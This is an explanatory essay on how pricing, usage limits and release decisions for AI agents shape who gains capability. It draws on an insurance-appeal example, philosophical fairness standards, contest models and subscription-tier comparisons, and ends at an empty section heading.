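# Equitable access to AI agents: how access rules affect who gains capability and power

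## What AI agents do and what it means to have access to them

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal its user sets, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or the user's email account. Programmers and businesses had agents first. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) dates their arrival among consumers to mid-2026. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released personal agents.

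Having access to an AI agent is more like having staff than owning a program. A person with one agent can hand over a job and do something else. An organisation with ten thousand agents can hand over ten thousand jobs. Who gets this help, and on what terms, depends largely on access rules: the prices, usage limits, approval requirements and release decisions of the companies that control the technology. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin, Gabriel and Hammond, October 2025, revised August 2026) introduced the term "agentic inequality" for the gaps in power and outcomes that open up when some people have no AI agents, or have fewer or weaker ones than others.

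### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot replies to a message and waits for the next one, while an agent may take dozens of actions between messages. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent makes a plan, takes a step, checks what happened and changes course if necessary. The loop continues until the agent finishes the job or has to ask a person for something.

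*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no accepted definition of an AI agent in the research literature. Companies' definitions differ too. OpenAI emphasises that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasises that the model directs its own process and use of tools. To decide which commercial products to include, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) set working criteria: a system had to do most of a task without continuous supervision, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things in its surroundings (which requires permission to write as well as read), and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. Search assistants that only retrieve and summarise web pages do not meet these criteria. The same chat window may offer both kinds of service, however, and Staufer and colleagues point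 out that users may not anticipate when a request will trigger real actions.

### One task from instruction to result

AI agents can help Americans appeal health insurers' refusals, since the work is tedious and most refusals go unchallenged. In 2024 the plans on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, refused about 85 million claims for care within their own networks. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), patients appealed fewer than 1% of these refusals, and insurers upheld 66% of those appealed. In the survey reported in the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, about half of the privately insured adults who reported a refusal had contested it. The two rates are not directly comparable because KFF's covers every rejected claim, including duplicates and forms with missing information, while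 the survey asked about refusals of care that a doctor had recommended. Many people in the survey did not appeal because they doubted that it would help, were unsure they had the right, or did not know whom to contact.

One patient the Commonwealth Fund interviewed, a woman in her forties called Sally, had an ultrasound on her gynaecologist's advice. She had phoned beforehand and was told her plan would cover it, but the insurer later refused to pay. When she tried to appeal, her calls were transferred and nobody returned her voicemails for days.

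Suppose she had given an agent a single instruction to get the bill covered. The agent would first read the refusal letter for the insurer's reason and the deadline. It would then log in to the insurer's website, download the policy and look for the clause on diagnostic imaging. If the insurer had called the scan medically unnecessary, the agent would search clinical guidelines on dense breast tissue and ask the gynaecologist for a supporting note. If the clinic had entered the wrong billing code, the agent would instead ask the clinic to resubmit the claim. A programmer writing a fixed script would have to foresee every such possibility, whereas an agent can revise its plan when it encounters one.

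The agent should show Sally the appeal before filing it, because the document makes statements about her health in her name. Once she agrees, the agent submits the appeal and keeps checking for an answer. More than 60% of people in the survey who had received a decision on a claim appeal had waited a month or longer. If the insurer refuses again, the agent can work out whether Sally may go to an independent reviewer, whose ruling binds the insurer. Federal rules allow this review only for disputes about medical necessity. Few people file these external appeals, and KFF counted at least 5,881 in 2024.

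Existing services cover parts of this sequence. The nonprofit Counterforce Health uses AI models to check a patient's refusal letter against the policy and outside medical research, then draft an appeal for free, according to Kiowa County Press' *AI vs. AI*. The company Claimable charges $50 a case, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*. Patients using Counterforce still have to collect and upload the documents, though Managed Healthcare Executive reports that the nonprofit is also developing a voice product to phone insurers.

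It is hard to say how many more appeals would succeed. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* cites an 82% reversal rate for appeals against refusals of advance approval in Medicare Advantage, the privately run plans for older and disabled Americans. But the people who appeal now probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so an agent that contested every refusal would likely win less often. Doctors are also turning to AI for appeals.

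### What it takes to run one

Sally's agent needs a model, the trained AI system that interprets the letter and chooses the next step. Users seldom control the model. Almost all of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, and only model developers in the United States and China run their own. A price rise or an outage at one of those companies therefore affects users of many agents offered under other brands.

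The model also needs software around it, which engineers call a harness. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, defines a harness as the infrastructure that mediates between a model's output and external action. The harness records what the agent has done, passes requests to tools, asks for approvals and lets work resume after an interruption. Without it, a dropped connection might leave Sally's agent with no record that it had already filed the appeal.

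The choice of harness affects results substantially. *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 60 practical tasks, such as scheduling meetings by email and reconciling contradictory sources, which took about eight minutes and more than 20 tool calls each on average. Changing only the harness moved one model's score by as much as 18 points. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared seven harnesses on coding problems and found that how much a weaker harness lowered scores depended on the model. The nanobot harness trailed the best by 10.3 percentage points with one model but by only 2.1 with another. These figures come from particular products tested in the first half of 2026 and will date quickly, but it should remain true for longer that two people with the same model can have agents that perform very differently.

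An agent also needs permission to act. The user has to give it access to an email account or an insurer's portal, and Anthropic describes settings that let a user always allow an action, require approval for it or block it. A website's owner can also object to an agent's visits. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet agent did not identify itself as an agent when it visited Amazon's site. Perplexity has argued that an assistant that fetches content for a user works like a human assistant. If Sally's insurer blocked automated visitors, her agent could not use the portal and could only write letters for her.

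Finally, the agent consumes computing time, which developers usually meter in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 software problems and found that an agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code. The main cause is that the agent feeds its whole history back into the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, then after 40 steps the history is 40,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 820,000. Developers can charge less for repeated text, yet input still made up most of the cost in the study. The most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and models systematically underestimated how many tokens they would use. Someone on a tight budget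 therefore cannot be sure what a task will cost, and pays even if it fails. The study covers only coding, mostly with models from 2025, so the ratio for an insurance appeal could be quite different.

Companies package all this into access tiers, which are set by price or approval and differ in models, limits and speed. A free tier might offer a weaker model and stop after a few long tasks, while a business contract provides the strongest public model and many agents at once. Even public models can differ widely in performance and cost. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, the top scorer completed 62.2% of the work at an average of $1.29 a task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, scored 43.7% at $0.20.

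### Availability, quality and quantity

Sharp and colleagues distinguish three dimensions on which users differ. One is availability, which is whether someone can use an agent at all. In practice, this depends on structural conditions (a device, a connection, a service that operates in the country, and an affordable price) and on personal ones, since a person who cannot tell an agent what to do, or is afraid to, gains little from a subscription.

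Quality is how capable the agent is. A ranking of models captures only part of this, because agents also differ in how long they can stay on track, how fast they work, which tools and accounts they can reach, and how well they recover from their own mistakes. An agent with an excellent model may help Sally less than one with a mediocre model if only the second can log in to the insurer's portal.

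Quantity is how many agents someone can run. Sally needs only one. An insurer with millions of claims, or a law firm that wants to search every past ruling for a useful precedent, could use thousands. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy on a given problem levelled off as a run grew more expensive, so more computing does not always improve the work. Running many agents should help most where the work divides into separate jobs, as claims handling does.

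Computers and the internet also produced divides, but Sharp and colleagues argue that agents need their own framework because they act as delegates, while earlier technologies served as tools. They draw two consequences from this difference, the first of which is delegation at scale. A spreadsheet makes an accountant faster, but a firm that wants a hundred times as much accounting still has to find many more accountants. With agents, the firm can multiply the amount of work done, and the limits become computing time and its ability to check the results. The need to check results may slow the growth of large organisations' advantage more than a count of their agents suggests.

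The other consequence is direct competition between agents. Sally's agent may one day argue with the insurer's agent, and her result would then depend on how her agent compares with the insurer's as well as on how good it is. Economists would call the stronger side's edge a positional advantage, a benefit that depends on having more or better than a rival. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) accepts that early evidence shows predictable losses for the side with the weaker agent, but leaves open whether this is more troubling than existing inequalities. Leaving that open seems right, because wealthy patients could always hire a lawyer, and a free agent of decent quality would bring other patients closer to them. The same paper expects agents to weaken online platforms' hold over their users, and Sharp and colleagues themselves acknowledge that agents could reduce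 existing divides under the right conditions.

### What the digital divide taught about access

Early policy on the digital divide, the gap between people with and without computers and the internet, focused on equipment and connections. Researchers came to think this focus was too narrow. Neil Selwyn, a sociologist of education, argued in 2004 for distinguishing formal access, where the technology is available in principle, from effective access, where people feel able to use it. Jan van Dijk's *The Deepening Divide* (2005) argued that people need motivation, then equipment, then skills before they reach meaningful use. On this view, closing the gap at one stage can still leave a gap at the next.

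Even without AI, people may not know what options they have. The right to appeal an insurance decision is widespread on paper, yet in a 2023 survey that KFF cites, only 40% of consumers believed they could take a case to a government agency or independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Agents add other uncertainties. In a study by Shome and colleagues, reported by Lassiter and Bent, participants did not know what an agent could do, how to instruct it or when they had to take over. Some hesitated to give an instruction because they could not tell how far the agent would go. Liu expects institutions with mature software teams to build reliable agents that they can inspect and replace, while poorer institutions depend on closed services, so the gaps between them could widen even as access to models improves.

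Someone who is afraid to use an agent will not benefit from a cheaper subscription, and training cannot give people access to capable models that their subscription tier excludes. Which access rules narrow these gaps, and which widen them? Narrowing them takes money for computing and can create safety risks. An agent that can read Sally's medical records and send email can also leak those records if an attacker hides instructions in a message it reads. Some developers reserve their strongest models for organisations they have vetted because of the harm those models could do if misused.

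## What fair access would require

Calling an access rule unfair requires some idea of what people are owed, and current law offers little guidance. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act deals with access to AI's benefits mainly through non-binding provisions. Philosophers have argued for decades about fair shares of money, medicine and schooling, and four of their standards can be applied to AI agents: equal access, a sufficient minimum for everyone, priority for the worst off, and equal opportunity in contests. These standards sometimes conflict, and how well each one works depends a good deal on what people use agents for.

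### Equal access

Equal access could mean equal availability, quantity or quality. Equal availability, in which everyone can use at least one agent, is a fairly low standard. Equal quantity would be odd, since a hospital has more work to delegate than a household. Sharp and colleagues give the example of drug researchers whose agents might run millions of simulations in parallel. Equal quality is more appealing, but it would stop a chemist from paying for a stronger model even when this left nobody else worse off.

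Equal shares may also be too small to use. In "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined ten people who each need five units of some resource, such as a medicine, to survive. If only forty units exist and each person gets four, all ten die, while an unequal division could save eight. Agents' work has similar thresholds. If an insurance appeal takes an agent 40 steps and everybody's allowance runs out after 30, nobody can complete an appeal.

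### A sufficient minimum

Frankfurt concluded that what matters morally is whether people have enough, and that inequality among those who do is not objectionable in itself. A proposal called universal basic agency takes much the same position on access to AI agents, although it borrows its vocabulary from John Rawls.

Rawls, an American political philosopher, held that a just society must fairly distribute "primary goods", which help people whatever they want from life. *Artificial Persons* (2026) gives his list as basic rights and liberties, freedom of movement and choice of occupation, the powers of public office, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. Sharp and colleagues describe universal basic agency as the view that access to AI agents is also a primary good, because an agent can serve almost any goal, and that justice therefore entitles every citizen to it. To satisfy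 this entitlement, people would have to be able to use agents good enough to make a real difference to them, so formal availability would not be enough. Others could still run stronger agents or more of them.

Universal basic agency allows some people stronger agents than others, and here it departs from Rawls, who started from equal shares and accepted inequalities of income and wealth only where they most benefit the least advantaged. Universal basic agency is closer in substance to Frankfurt because it has no such condition. Once everyone has reached the minimum, the gap above it can grow without limit.

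The emphasis on effective use is closer to the view of the economist Amartya Sen, who criticised Rawls in *Equality of What?* (1979). Sen objected that a list of primary goods takes "little note of the diversity of human beings". Two people with the same income are not equally well placed if one must spend part of it on a wheelchair and adapted transport. He proposed comparing capabilities instead, meaning what people are actually able to do and be. By this test, two people with identical subscriptions may have very unequal access if, for example, one is blind and the agent's approval screen does not work with her screen reader. Sen thought such differences were widespread, so a government could not treat them as rare exceptions to deal with later. To find out whether a guaranteed minimum worked, the government would have to count finished appeals as well as open accounts.

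Sharp and colleagues ask how good an agent must be to count as good enough, but they do not set a level, and any fixed level would probably go out of date. Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, recalls Adam Smith's remark that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, whereas a day-labourer in Smith's own time would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Cass suggests that a smartphone, a credit card and an address are now necessary in the same way. If landlords and public offices come to expect a complete, well-documented application within the hour, because most applicants have agents, then a person whose agent takes a day will fall below the minimum, even though the agent works as well as it ever did.

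### Priority to the worst off

Parfit (1991), in *Equality or Priority?*, described what he called the Priority View, which needs no threshold. It holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Parfit illustrated this with people high on a mountain, who struggle for air but would struggle just as much if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, a poor person's need for help is urgent because of how badly off she is, whether or not anyone else is rich.

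Suppose, to use figures from Parfit's lecture, that a developer can spend its next year's effort on one of two plans. The first leaves a well-served customer, A, at a welfare level of 20 and a poorly served one, B, at 10. The second puts A at 25 and B at 9. The second plan has the higher total, 34 against 30, but someone who gives priority to the worse off might choose the first, if one unit for B matters more than five for A. Parfit admitted that the view does not settle how much extra weight B should get, so people have to use their judgement.

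Under the priority view, expensive access tiers are acceptable if wealthy customers' subscriptions pay for a better free agent, because the people at the bottom gain and the widening gap is no objection. The view also directs help to people whose lives are going badly, who may not be the people with the worst agents. A well-off retired banker who has never opened an account would not get priority. The case is harder if the banker needs an agent to contest the refusal of treatment for a painful illness, while a much poorer neighbour wants one to find a cheap holiday. Parfit discussed a similar choice and thought it was not absurd to relieve the suffering first, but he pointed out that doing so ranks needs rather than people and is no longer egalitarian.

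Both the sufficient minimum and the Priority View are based on how well off people are in absolute terms. This is a problem when what a person gets depends on what a rival has.

### A benefits form and a flat

Someone who qualifies for a housing allowance needs an agent that can find the right form, complete it correctly and attach the evidence. A better agent may finish sooner, but it does not bring a larger allowance, and a neighbour's superb agent takes nothing away. A good enough agent really is enough here, and a guaranteed minimum can do the whole job. (The case changes if the office has a fixed budget and pays the earliest or most persuasive applicants.)

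Now suppose that two people want to rent the same flat. Each has an agent that watches for listings, gathers references and drafts an application, and the landlord picks one of them. A simple model of the first applicant's chance is

a / (a + b)

where a is the capability of her agent and b the capability of her rival's. Economists call this a Tullock contest function, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study how people spend money competing for political favours. If her agent has capability 1 and her rival's has 4, her chance is 1/5, or 20%. If both agents become twice as capable, it is 2/10, which is still 20%. If only hers doubles, it is 2/6, or 33%.

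In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called things like the flat positional goods. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, interprets the term as scarce goods whose supply can increase little or not at all, at least for some time, without a loss of quality. Technology can produce more phones for everyone, but two desirable flats will go to the two households that can outbid the rest. A better agent gives its user an advantage over other bidders, but not a lasting one. *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), the Harvard Crimson's review of Hirsch's book, illustrates the problem with a man at the circus who stands on tiptoe to see better, then loses his advantage when the rest of the crowd does the same.

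A guaranteed minimum set in absolute terms keeps helping people who have forms to fill in, but it helps people in contests less and less as their rivals upgrade. Suppose a government guarantees everyone an agent of capability 2. The first applicant's chance rises to 33%, then falls to 20% when her rival upgrades to an agent of capability 8 and to 11% when he reaches 16, although her own agent never gets worse. To hold her chance steady, the government would have to tie the minimum to the rival's agent. If her agent has a fraction s of its capability, her chance is s/(1+s), so an agent half as capable gives her a 33% chance, and a 40% chance requires one two-thirds as capable.

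The effect also depends on whether the help goes to everyone or only to those below the line. A credit that added one unit to both agents would turn 1 against 4 into 2 against 5 and raise her chance to 29%, a little less than if only she received it. Neither scheme creates another flat, so her rival loses whatever chance she gains.

Hirsch also thought that such competition tends to waste effort, and the model supports this. Suppose that getting the flat is worth $1,000 to each of the two applicants and that a unit of agent capability costs $1. Each will keep spending until another dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of extra chance, which happens when both have spent $250. Together they have then spent $500 for the same even odds they would have had if each had spent $1.

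Cass, writing mainly about education and jobs, discusses two ways to help the weaker side without improving her agent: increasing the supply of the prize, and weakening the link between having an advantage and winning. A second flat would end the contest. A lottery would remove the link, and a landlord who accepted only a short standard form would weaken it, since a clever agent could add little. Raising both capabilities to a power r adds this weakening to the model, so that the chance becomes aʳ/(aʳ + bʳ). Setting r = 1 gives the original formula, and r = 0 gives a coin toss. At r = ½, an agent of capability 1 has a 33% chance against one of capability 4, the same chance the first applicant would have at r = 1 if her agent's capability doubled.

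The true value of r for flats is unknown, although experiments in which agents bargain with each other give some idea of how much a stronger agent gains. Capability is also not really a single number. But the main result holds for any r, because doubling both sides' capability does not change the odds.

Equal opportunity in contests would require that people's chances depend little on which agents they can afford. That seems excessive for a restaurant table but reasonable for a home, a job or a court case. This requirement is strongest in politics. Cass argues that a person's standing as a citizen is relative to other people's, so a government cannot make up for inferior standing by producing more of it. Sharp and colleagues worry that wealthy interests could overwhelm a public consultation with swarms of agents. Giving every citizen one agent to write comments would help them take part,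 but would not give them an equal voice if a company could still use ten thousand.

### The levelling-down objection

If gaps in access cause the harm, a government could also narrow them by reducing the access of those who have the most, for example by limiting how many agents anyone may run. This raises what Parfit called the Levelling Down Objection. Egalitarians who hold that inequality is bad in itself must say that removing it is in one way an improvement, however it happens. On their view, it would be in one way better if the sighted lost their eyes, even though the blind gained nothing. It would also be in one way better if a fault shut down every premium agent service for a year, even though this helped no one.

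Egalitarians can reply that they value other things too, and would regret the shutdown on balance. Parfit (2012) rejected this reply because the objection is to finding anything good in the shutdown at all. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Larry Temkin resists the objection more directly, holding that an outcome can be worse in some respect even if it is worse for no one. Parfit himself described another reply, that people may think inequality unjust when someone is responsible for it without thinking it bad in itself. They can then say that those who have less through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised up, but no claim that others be brought down.

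Levelling down does seem to help somebody in a contest, so contests call for a different reply. If the rival's agent is cut from 4 to 2, the first applicant's chance rises from 20% to 33%. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift made the general claim in 2006 that levelling down positional goods benefits those who have less of them. Tyssedal thinks they were wrong. He imagines ten people competing for three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If the gaps in education narrow but the order stays the same, the same three people get the jobs. If the gaps are removed, employers will find some other way to choose, which may or may not favour those who lost before.

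His point about narrower gaps holds only if the top-ranked candidates always win. Where luck or a landlord's taste plays a role, narrowing a gap does change the odds, as the formula shows. His other point seems right and important for agents. A landlord who receives two equally polished applications may fall back on income or family connections, and the applicant with the weaker agent could easily end up worse off than before. Capping agents can make a contest more even and save both sides some wasted spending, but it doesn't increase the number of people who get housing.

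A cap also reduces the benefits of agents outside the contest, since the agents that help someone get a flat could also help with medical research. Cass notes a similar loss if governments removed the advantages of the highly educated, because everyone else benefits from their expertise. Changing the landlord's application form seems better than a general limit on agents.

The levelling-down objection does not apply to safety restrictions that protect people. If a developer withholds a model because criminals would use it to break into hospitals' computers, the hospitals' patients benefit. The restriction may still be wider than the danger requires. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes that websites that block agents should do so in response to concrete risks of harm and use the least restrictive means that works. The same test would suit developers, although the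 harm from a new model may be hard to demonstrate before its release.

### People who choose not to use agents

Sharp and colleagues note that some people may refuse to use agents for ethical or practical reasons, and a gap that results from such choices looks less like an injustice. Sen's approach can account for this well because it is based on what people are able to do. In his later work he contrasted a person who starves with a person who fasts, who may eat equally little but could have eaten.

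The objection is weaker where people would lose something important by refusing to use an agent. If a benefits office redesigned its procedures for agents, a man who did not want software reading his medical records would have to give up either his privacy or his allowance. He should be able to claim by telephone or on paper. It is less clear what he is owed when he competes for a flat against applicants who use agents. Refusing lowers his chance of getting it, and unless the landlord changes how applicants compete, the only way to prevent that is to restrict everyone else. It also matters why someone refuses. A person who has never seen what an agent can do, or who is afraid of breaking something, has not chosen in the same sense as someone who refuses to protect his privacy.

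### The comparison with lawyers

Societies already let the rich buy better legal and financial advice. Sharp and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether people should judge inequality in AI agents by the same standards or whether agents' scalability and autonomy call for stricter ones.

The argument for holding AI agents to the same standards as lawyers is that legal representation was unequal before agents existed. Even a mediocre agent narrows the gap between a tenant who could never afford a lawyer and a landlord who already could. It would be perverse to delay a cheaper substitute because it fails a fairness test that lawyers have never passed.

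High legal fees have also protected people. A company with 5,000 flats would not pay a lawyer to fight over every $300 deposit, because the lawyer would cost more than that, but it could use an agent to contest all of them. Tenants might then lose a little in each of many dealings, which the law is not well suited to address. Sharp and colleagues observe that the disadvantage may come from many asymmetries adding up, with no single wrong that a court could put right. Societies have also used cost as an excuse for not providing everyone with a lawyer. That excuse is weaker for agents, because training a lawyer takes years, while running another copy of an existing agent takes only computing time.

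Societies have never fully tolerated unequal access to lawyers either. Since *Gideon v. Wainwright* in 1963, American states have had to provide a lawyer for people who face serious criminal charges and cannot pay for one, though tenants facing eviction generally have no such right. The distinction reflects how much a person stands to lose and how powerful the opponent is. By the same reasoning, agents probably deserve stricter treatment, but only where an organisation can use thousands of them against individuals in disputes over their homes, incomes or freedom, and not where one person merely has a better holiday planner than another.

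### Cash instead of agents

A government with $20 a month to spend on each poor household could provide either agent credit or cash. If companies sell the same credit for $20, cash seems at least as good, since a household can buy the credit or, if it prefers, pay for heating instead. Income is already on Rawls's list of primary goods. This argument is strong for private uses such as planning trips or learning a language.

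Giving people cash does not help where money cannot buy what they need, such as a model that its developer reserves for approved users or an agent that works well in a language the companies neglect. Someone who cannot direct an agent may need a person's help more than credit or cash. In the competition for flats, some of the cash would go to landlords, because tenants with more money bid up the rent. And when a public office makes an agent the practical way to claim a benefit, it should supply the agent itself, much as a court supplies an interpreter rather than the money to hire one.

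Elsewhere, a government that was unsure could let households choose between the credit and its cost in cash. Many would probably take the cash, though some of them would never have had the chance to find out what an agent could do for them.

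## How prices, usage limits and speed divide users

For a household that chose the credit, $20 a month would buy either the cheapest OpenAI plan with a personal agent or the cheapest Anthropic plan that lets a user hand off a task. Below that price, both companies mostly offer chatbots. Subscribers can pay more for additional usage, stronger models, faster work and earlier access to new products.

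### What free, $20 and $100 plans include

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, free users get a model called GPT-5.6 Luna and unlimited everyday text chats, with separate limits on file uploads, images and data analysis. They may also see ads in some countries. Plus costs $20 a month and offers higher limits, faster responses and priority at busy times, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?*. It now includes Dots, personal agents that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Plus subscribers can use a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, in ChatGPT Work and in the coding agent Codex, but for ordinary chat OpenAI reserves that model for business customers and its Pro plans, which start at $100.

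Anthropic's free users can use two of its models, Sonnet and Haiku, but cannot hand off or schedule tasks. The Pro plan, which costs $20 a month according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan*, lets users do both and adds the Opus model. Pro subscribers must buy usage credits to use Fable, the strongest model listed. The Max plan costs $100, has five times Pro's limits, and lets subscribers use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable.

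Google charges $19.99 for its AI Pro plan and at least $99.99 for Ultra, according to The Decoder's *Google overhauls its AI subscriptions at I/O 2026* (2026). It is more generous to free users with its coding agent, Jules, which they can use for 15 tasks a day, according to Google's *Limits and Plans*. That list still has Gemini 3 Pro as the newest model, so its numbers may be out of date.

| | Free | About $20 a month | $100 a month or more |
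|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-5.6 Luna; no Dots | GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex; Dots | GPT-6 Astra in chat too; Dots; larger allowances; fastest mode at $500 |
| Claude | Sonnet and Haiku; no handing off of tasks | Adds Opus and handing off of tasks; Fable costs extra | At least five times the $20 plan's weekly usage, up to half of it on Fable; priority at busy times |
| Gemini | Basic limits | Four times the free limits | Up to 20 times the free limits |
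| Jules | 15 tasks a day, 3 at once | 100 tasks a day, 15 at once | 300 tasks a day, 60 at once |

Paying five times as much for Claude buys five times the basic allowance, so heavier users get no bulk discount on it. Their advantage comes from extras, such as using Fable within the allowance and getting priority at busy times. For someone like Sally, who has one insurance appeal to file, going from free to $20 probably matters much more than going from $20 to $100. Sharp and colleagues expect this general pattern of broad access to basic systems and continuing inequality in the most valuable uses.

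### What one attempt costs

Software developers and a growing number of businesses pay by the token. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, compared with $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol. A customer who chooses the stronger model pays five times as much for the same number of tokens.

Take an invented model that costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If an agent reads 2 million tokens and writes 200,000 in one attempt at a task, the attempt costs

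2 × $8 + 0.2 × $40 = $16 + $8 = $24.

The same attempt would cost $30 at Astra's rates and $6 at Sol's. These figures exclude the discount for recently processed text, for which OpenAI charges a tenth of the input price. If the invented model had the same discount and 1.8 million of the 2 million input tokens were repeated, the attempt would cost about $11. Anthropic's standard discount lasts five minutes, so an agent that waits half an hour for its user's approval may have to process its whole history again at full price.

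Agents often fail, and a user with money can try again. Suppose that each attempt costs $24 and succeeds half the time, and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, so a user who spends $120 on five attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success.

Most of that gain comes early. A second $24 attempt raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%, while a fifth adds only three percentage points, so someone who can afford two attempts is not far behind someone who can afford five. The gap is much wider on hard tasks. If each attempt succeeds only 5% of the time, five attempts give a 23% chance of success, and reaching 92% takes 50 attempts and $1,200.

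Users who can wait also spend less. A user who runs the attempts one after another, stopping at the first success or after the fifth failure, spends $46.50 on average. A user who launches all five at once spends $120 every time. The extra $73.50 only buys a faster result, which matters to a law firm with a hearing tomorrow but hardly at all to someone who can leave the agent running overnight.

### When many cheap attempts can replace an expensive one

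Repeated attempts with a weaker agent could also help people who cannot afford a strong one. Suppose a strong agent costs $24 an attempt and succeeds 50% of the time, while a weaker agent costs $2 and succeeds 10% of the time. Seven attempts with the weaker agent cost $14 and give a 52% chance of at least one success. Twelve attempts cost $24 and give a 72% chance. Repetition stops saving money if the weaker agent succeeds too rarely. At a 1% success rate, it would need 69 attempts, costing $138, to match the strong agent's 50%.

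The calculation assumes that the user can recognise a success. A programmer can run twelve versions of a program against a set of tests and keep one that passes. Sally can't file twelve appeals to see which one the insurer accepts, and she may not be able to tell which of twelve drafts makes the best medical argument. If she picks one at random, her chance is back to 10%, however many drafts she has paid for. Checking twelve drafts at ten minutes each also takes two hours, which can cancel out the time the agent was meant to save.

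Running several agents on the same question helps much less when nobody can check their answers and the agents have to vote. Suppose five agents independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority will be right 68% of the time, but at least one agent will be right 99% of the time, so a user who can check the answers will almost always find a correct one. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 32% of the time, which is worse than using a single agent.

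Failures must also be independent, but copies of one agent tend to fail for the same reasons. Suppose that one task in five is impossible for the agent that succeeds half the time, perhaps because a website blocks it, and that it succeeds in 62.5% of its attempts at the others. Its average success rate is still 50%, but five attempts now produce a success on only 79% of tasks. Paying for more copies cannot raise that above 80%, so a user who wants a higher rate needs a different agent.

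The research that Sharp and colleagues review is broadly consistent with this arithmetic. Li and colleagues (2024) found that adding agents can improve performance on complex tasks, with larger gains on harder ones. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that teams working in parallel can finish sooner without losing accuracy. But work by Yang and colleagues (2026) and Xu and colleagues (2026) suggests that returns can diminish sharply when the agents are very alike, because their outputs increasingly overlap. Groups that mix models, instructions, tools or roles do better, and several limited agents can sometimes outperform a single more advanced one.

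This helps people with small budgets only up to a point. A company can hold accounts with several AI developers and pay engineers to make the different agents work together, while a person with one subscription mostly gets more copies of the same model.

### Running agents in parallel

The limits on Jules show how much the number of simultaneous agents can matter. Suppose a user has 60 separate coding tasks that each take an hour. An Ultra subscriber can run all 60 at once and finish in an hour. A Pro subscriber can run 15 at a time and needs four hours. A free user can run three at a time but reaches the daily limit after 15 tasks, so the job takes a little over three days.

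All three might end up with equally good code, but the subscribers could see the results sooner, correct their instructions and start again. At 300 tasks a day, the Ultra subscriber could run the whole project about 15 times in three days. She probably couldn't read 300 results a day, though, so most individuals would get much less from the top tier than its limits suggest. A firm with a large staff or good automatic tests would get more. Sharp and colleagues warn that high prices for large groups of agents could exclude individuals and smaller organisations from this kind of delegation.

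### Usage caps

Subscriptions have a fixed price but limit how much a user can do. Claude's Pro and Max plans have one limit that resets every five hours and another that resets every week. In May 2026, David Bachman, a professor of mathematics, data science and computer science, described the effect on students in *The New Digital Divide*. He found that the $20 plans for Claude and Codex would cut him off in under an hour of sustained agent use. At $100 a month, he wrote, a student could work for several hours at a time and learn to manage several agents at once. This is one teacher's experience, and the companies have since changed their limits, but it illustrates why a cap hurts most when work comes in bursts. A student who uses an agent for 50 minutes and then has to wait four hours may miss a deadline that evening, even with plenty of weekly allowance left.

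Tech Policy Press published a similar hypothetical about Maria, who owns a taqueria in Laredo. She faces a landlord's lawyer, an insurer and a competitor who all use AI, while she has a free chatbot that times out. The article proposes publicly funded tokens for every American. Free plans have improved for conversation, since ChatGPT no longer limits everyday text chats. A chatbot could now explain Maria's eviction notice at any length, but it couldn't carry out the response for her. She couldn't buy a little extra usage on Claude either, because Anthropic sells usage credits only to paying subscribers.

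Companies can also change what a fixed price buys. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would lower the allowance on its $200 plan without lowering the price, and an earlier version of OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* attributed the cut to "increasingly efficient models". A smaller allowance may cover as much work if each task needs fewer tokens, but subscribers would have had to take that on trust. OpenAI then cancelled the cut. The current version of the document instead doubles the allowances for Work and Codex on the $100 and $500 plans and raises the lower allowance at $200 to match the higher one. It leaves the $20 Plus plan unchanged, so the gap in allowances between $20 and $100 subscribers grew without any change in price.

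Caps have a fair purpose, because without them a few people running agents all night could slow the service for everyone on the same plan. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* gives fair access as one reason for reserving the right to impose further limits. But users can't tell from "five times Pro" how many tasks they can finish, because tasks vary greatly in how much of the limit they use. Whether companies should have to disclose more about what each tier can do is a question for regulation.

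### Paying for speed

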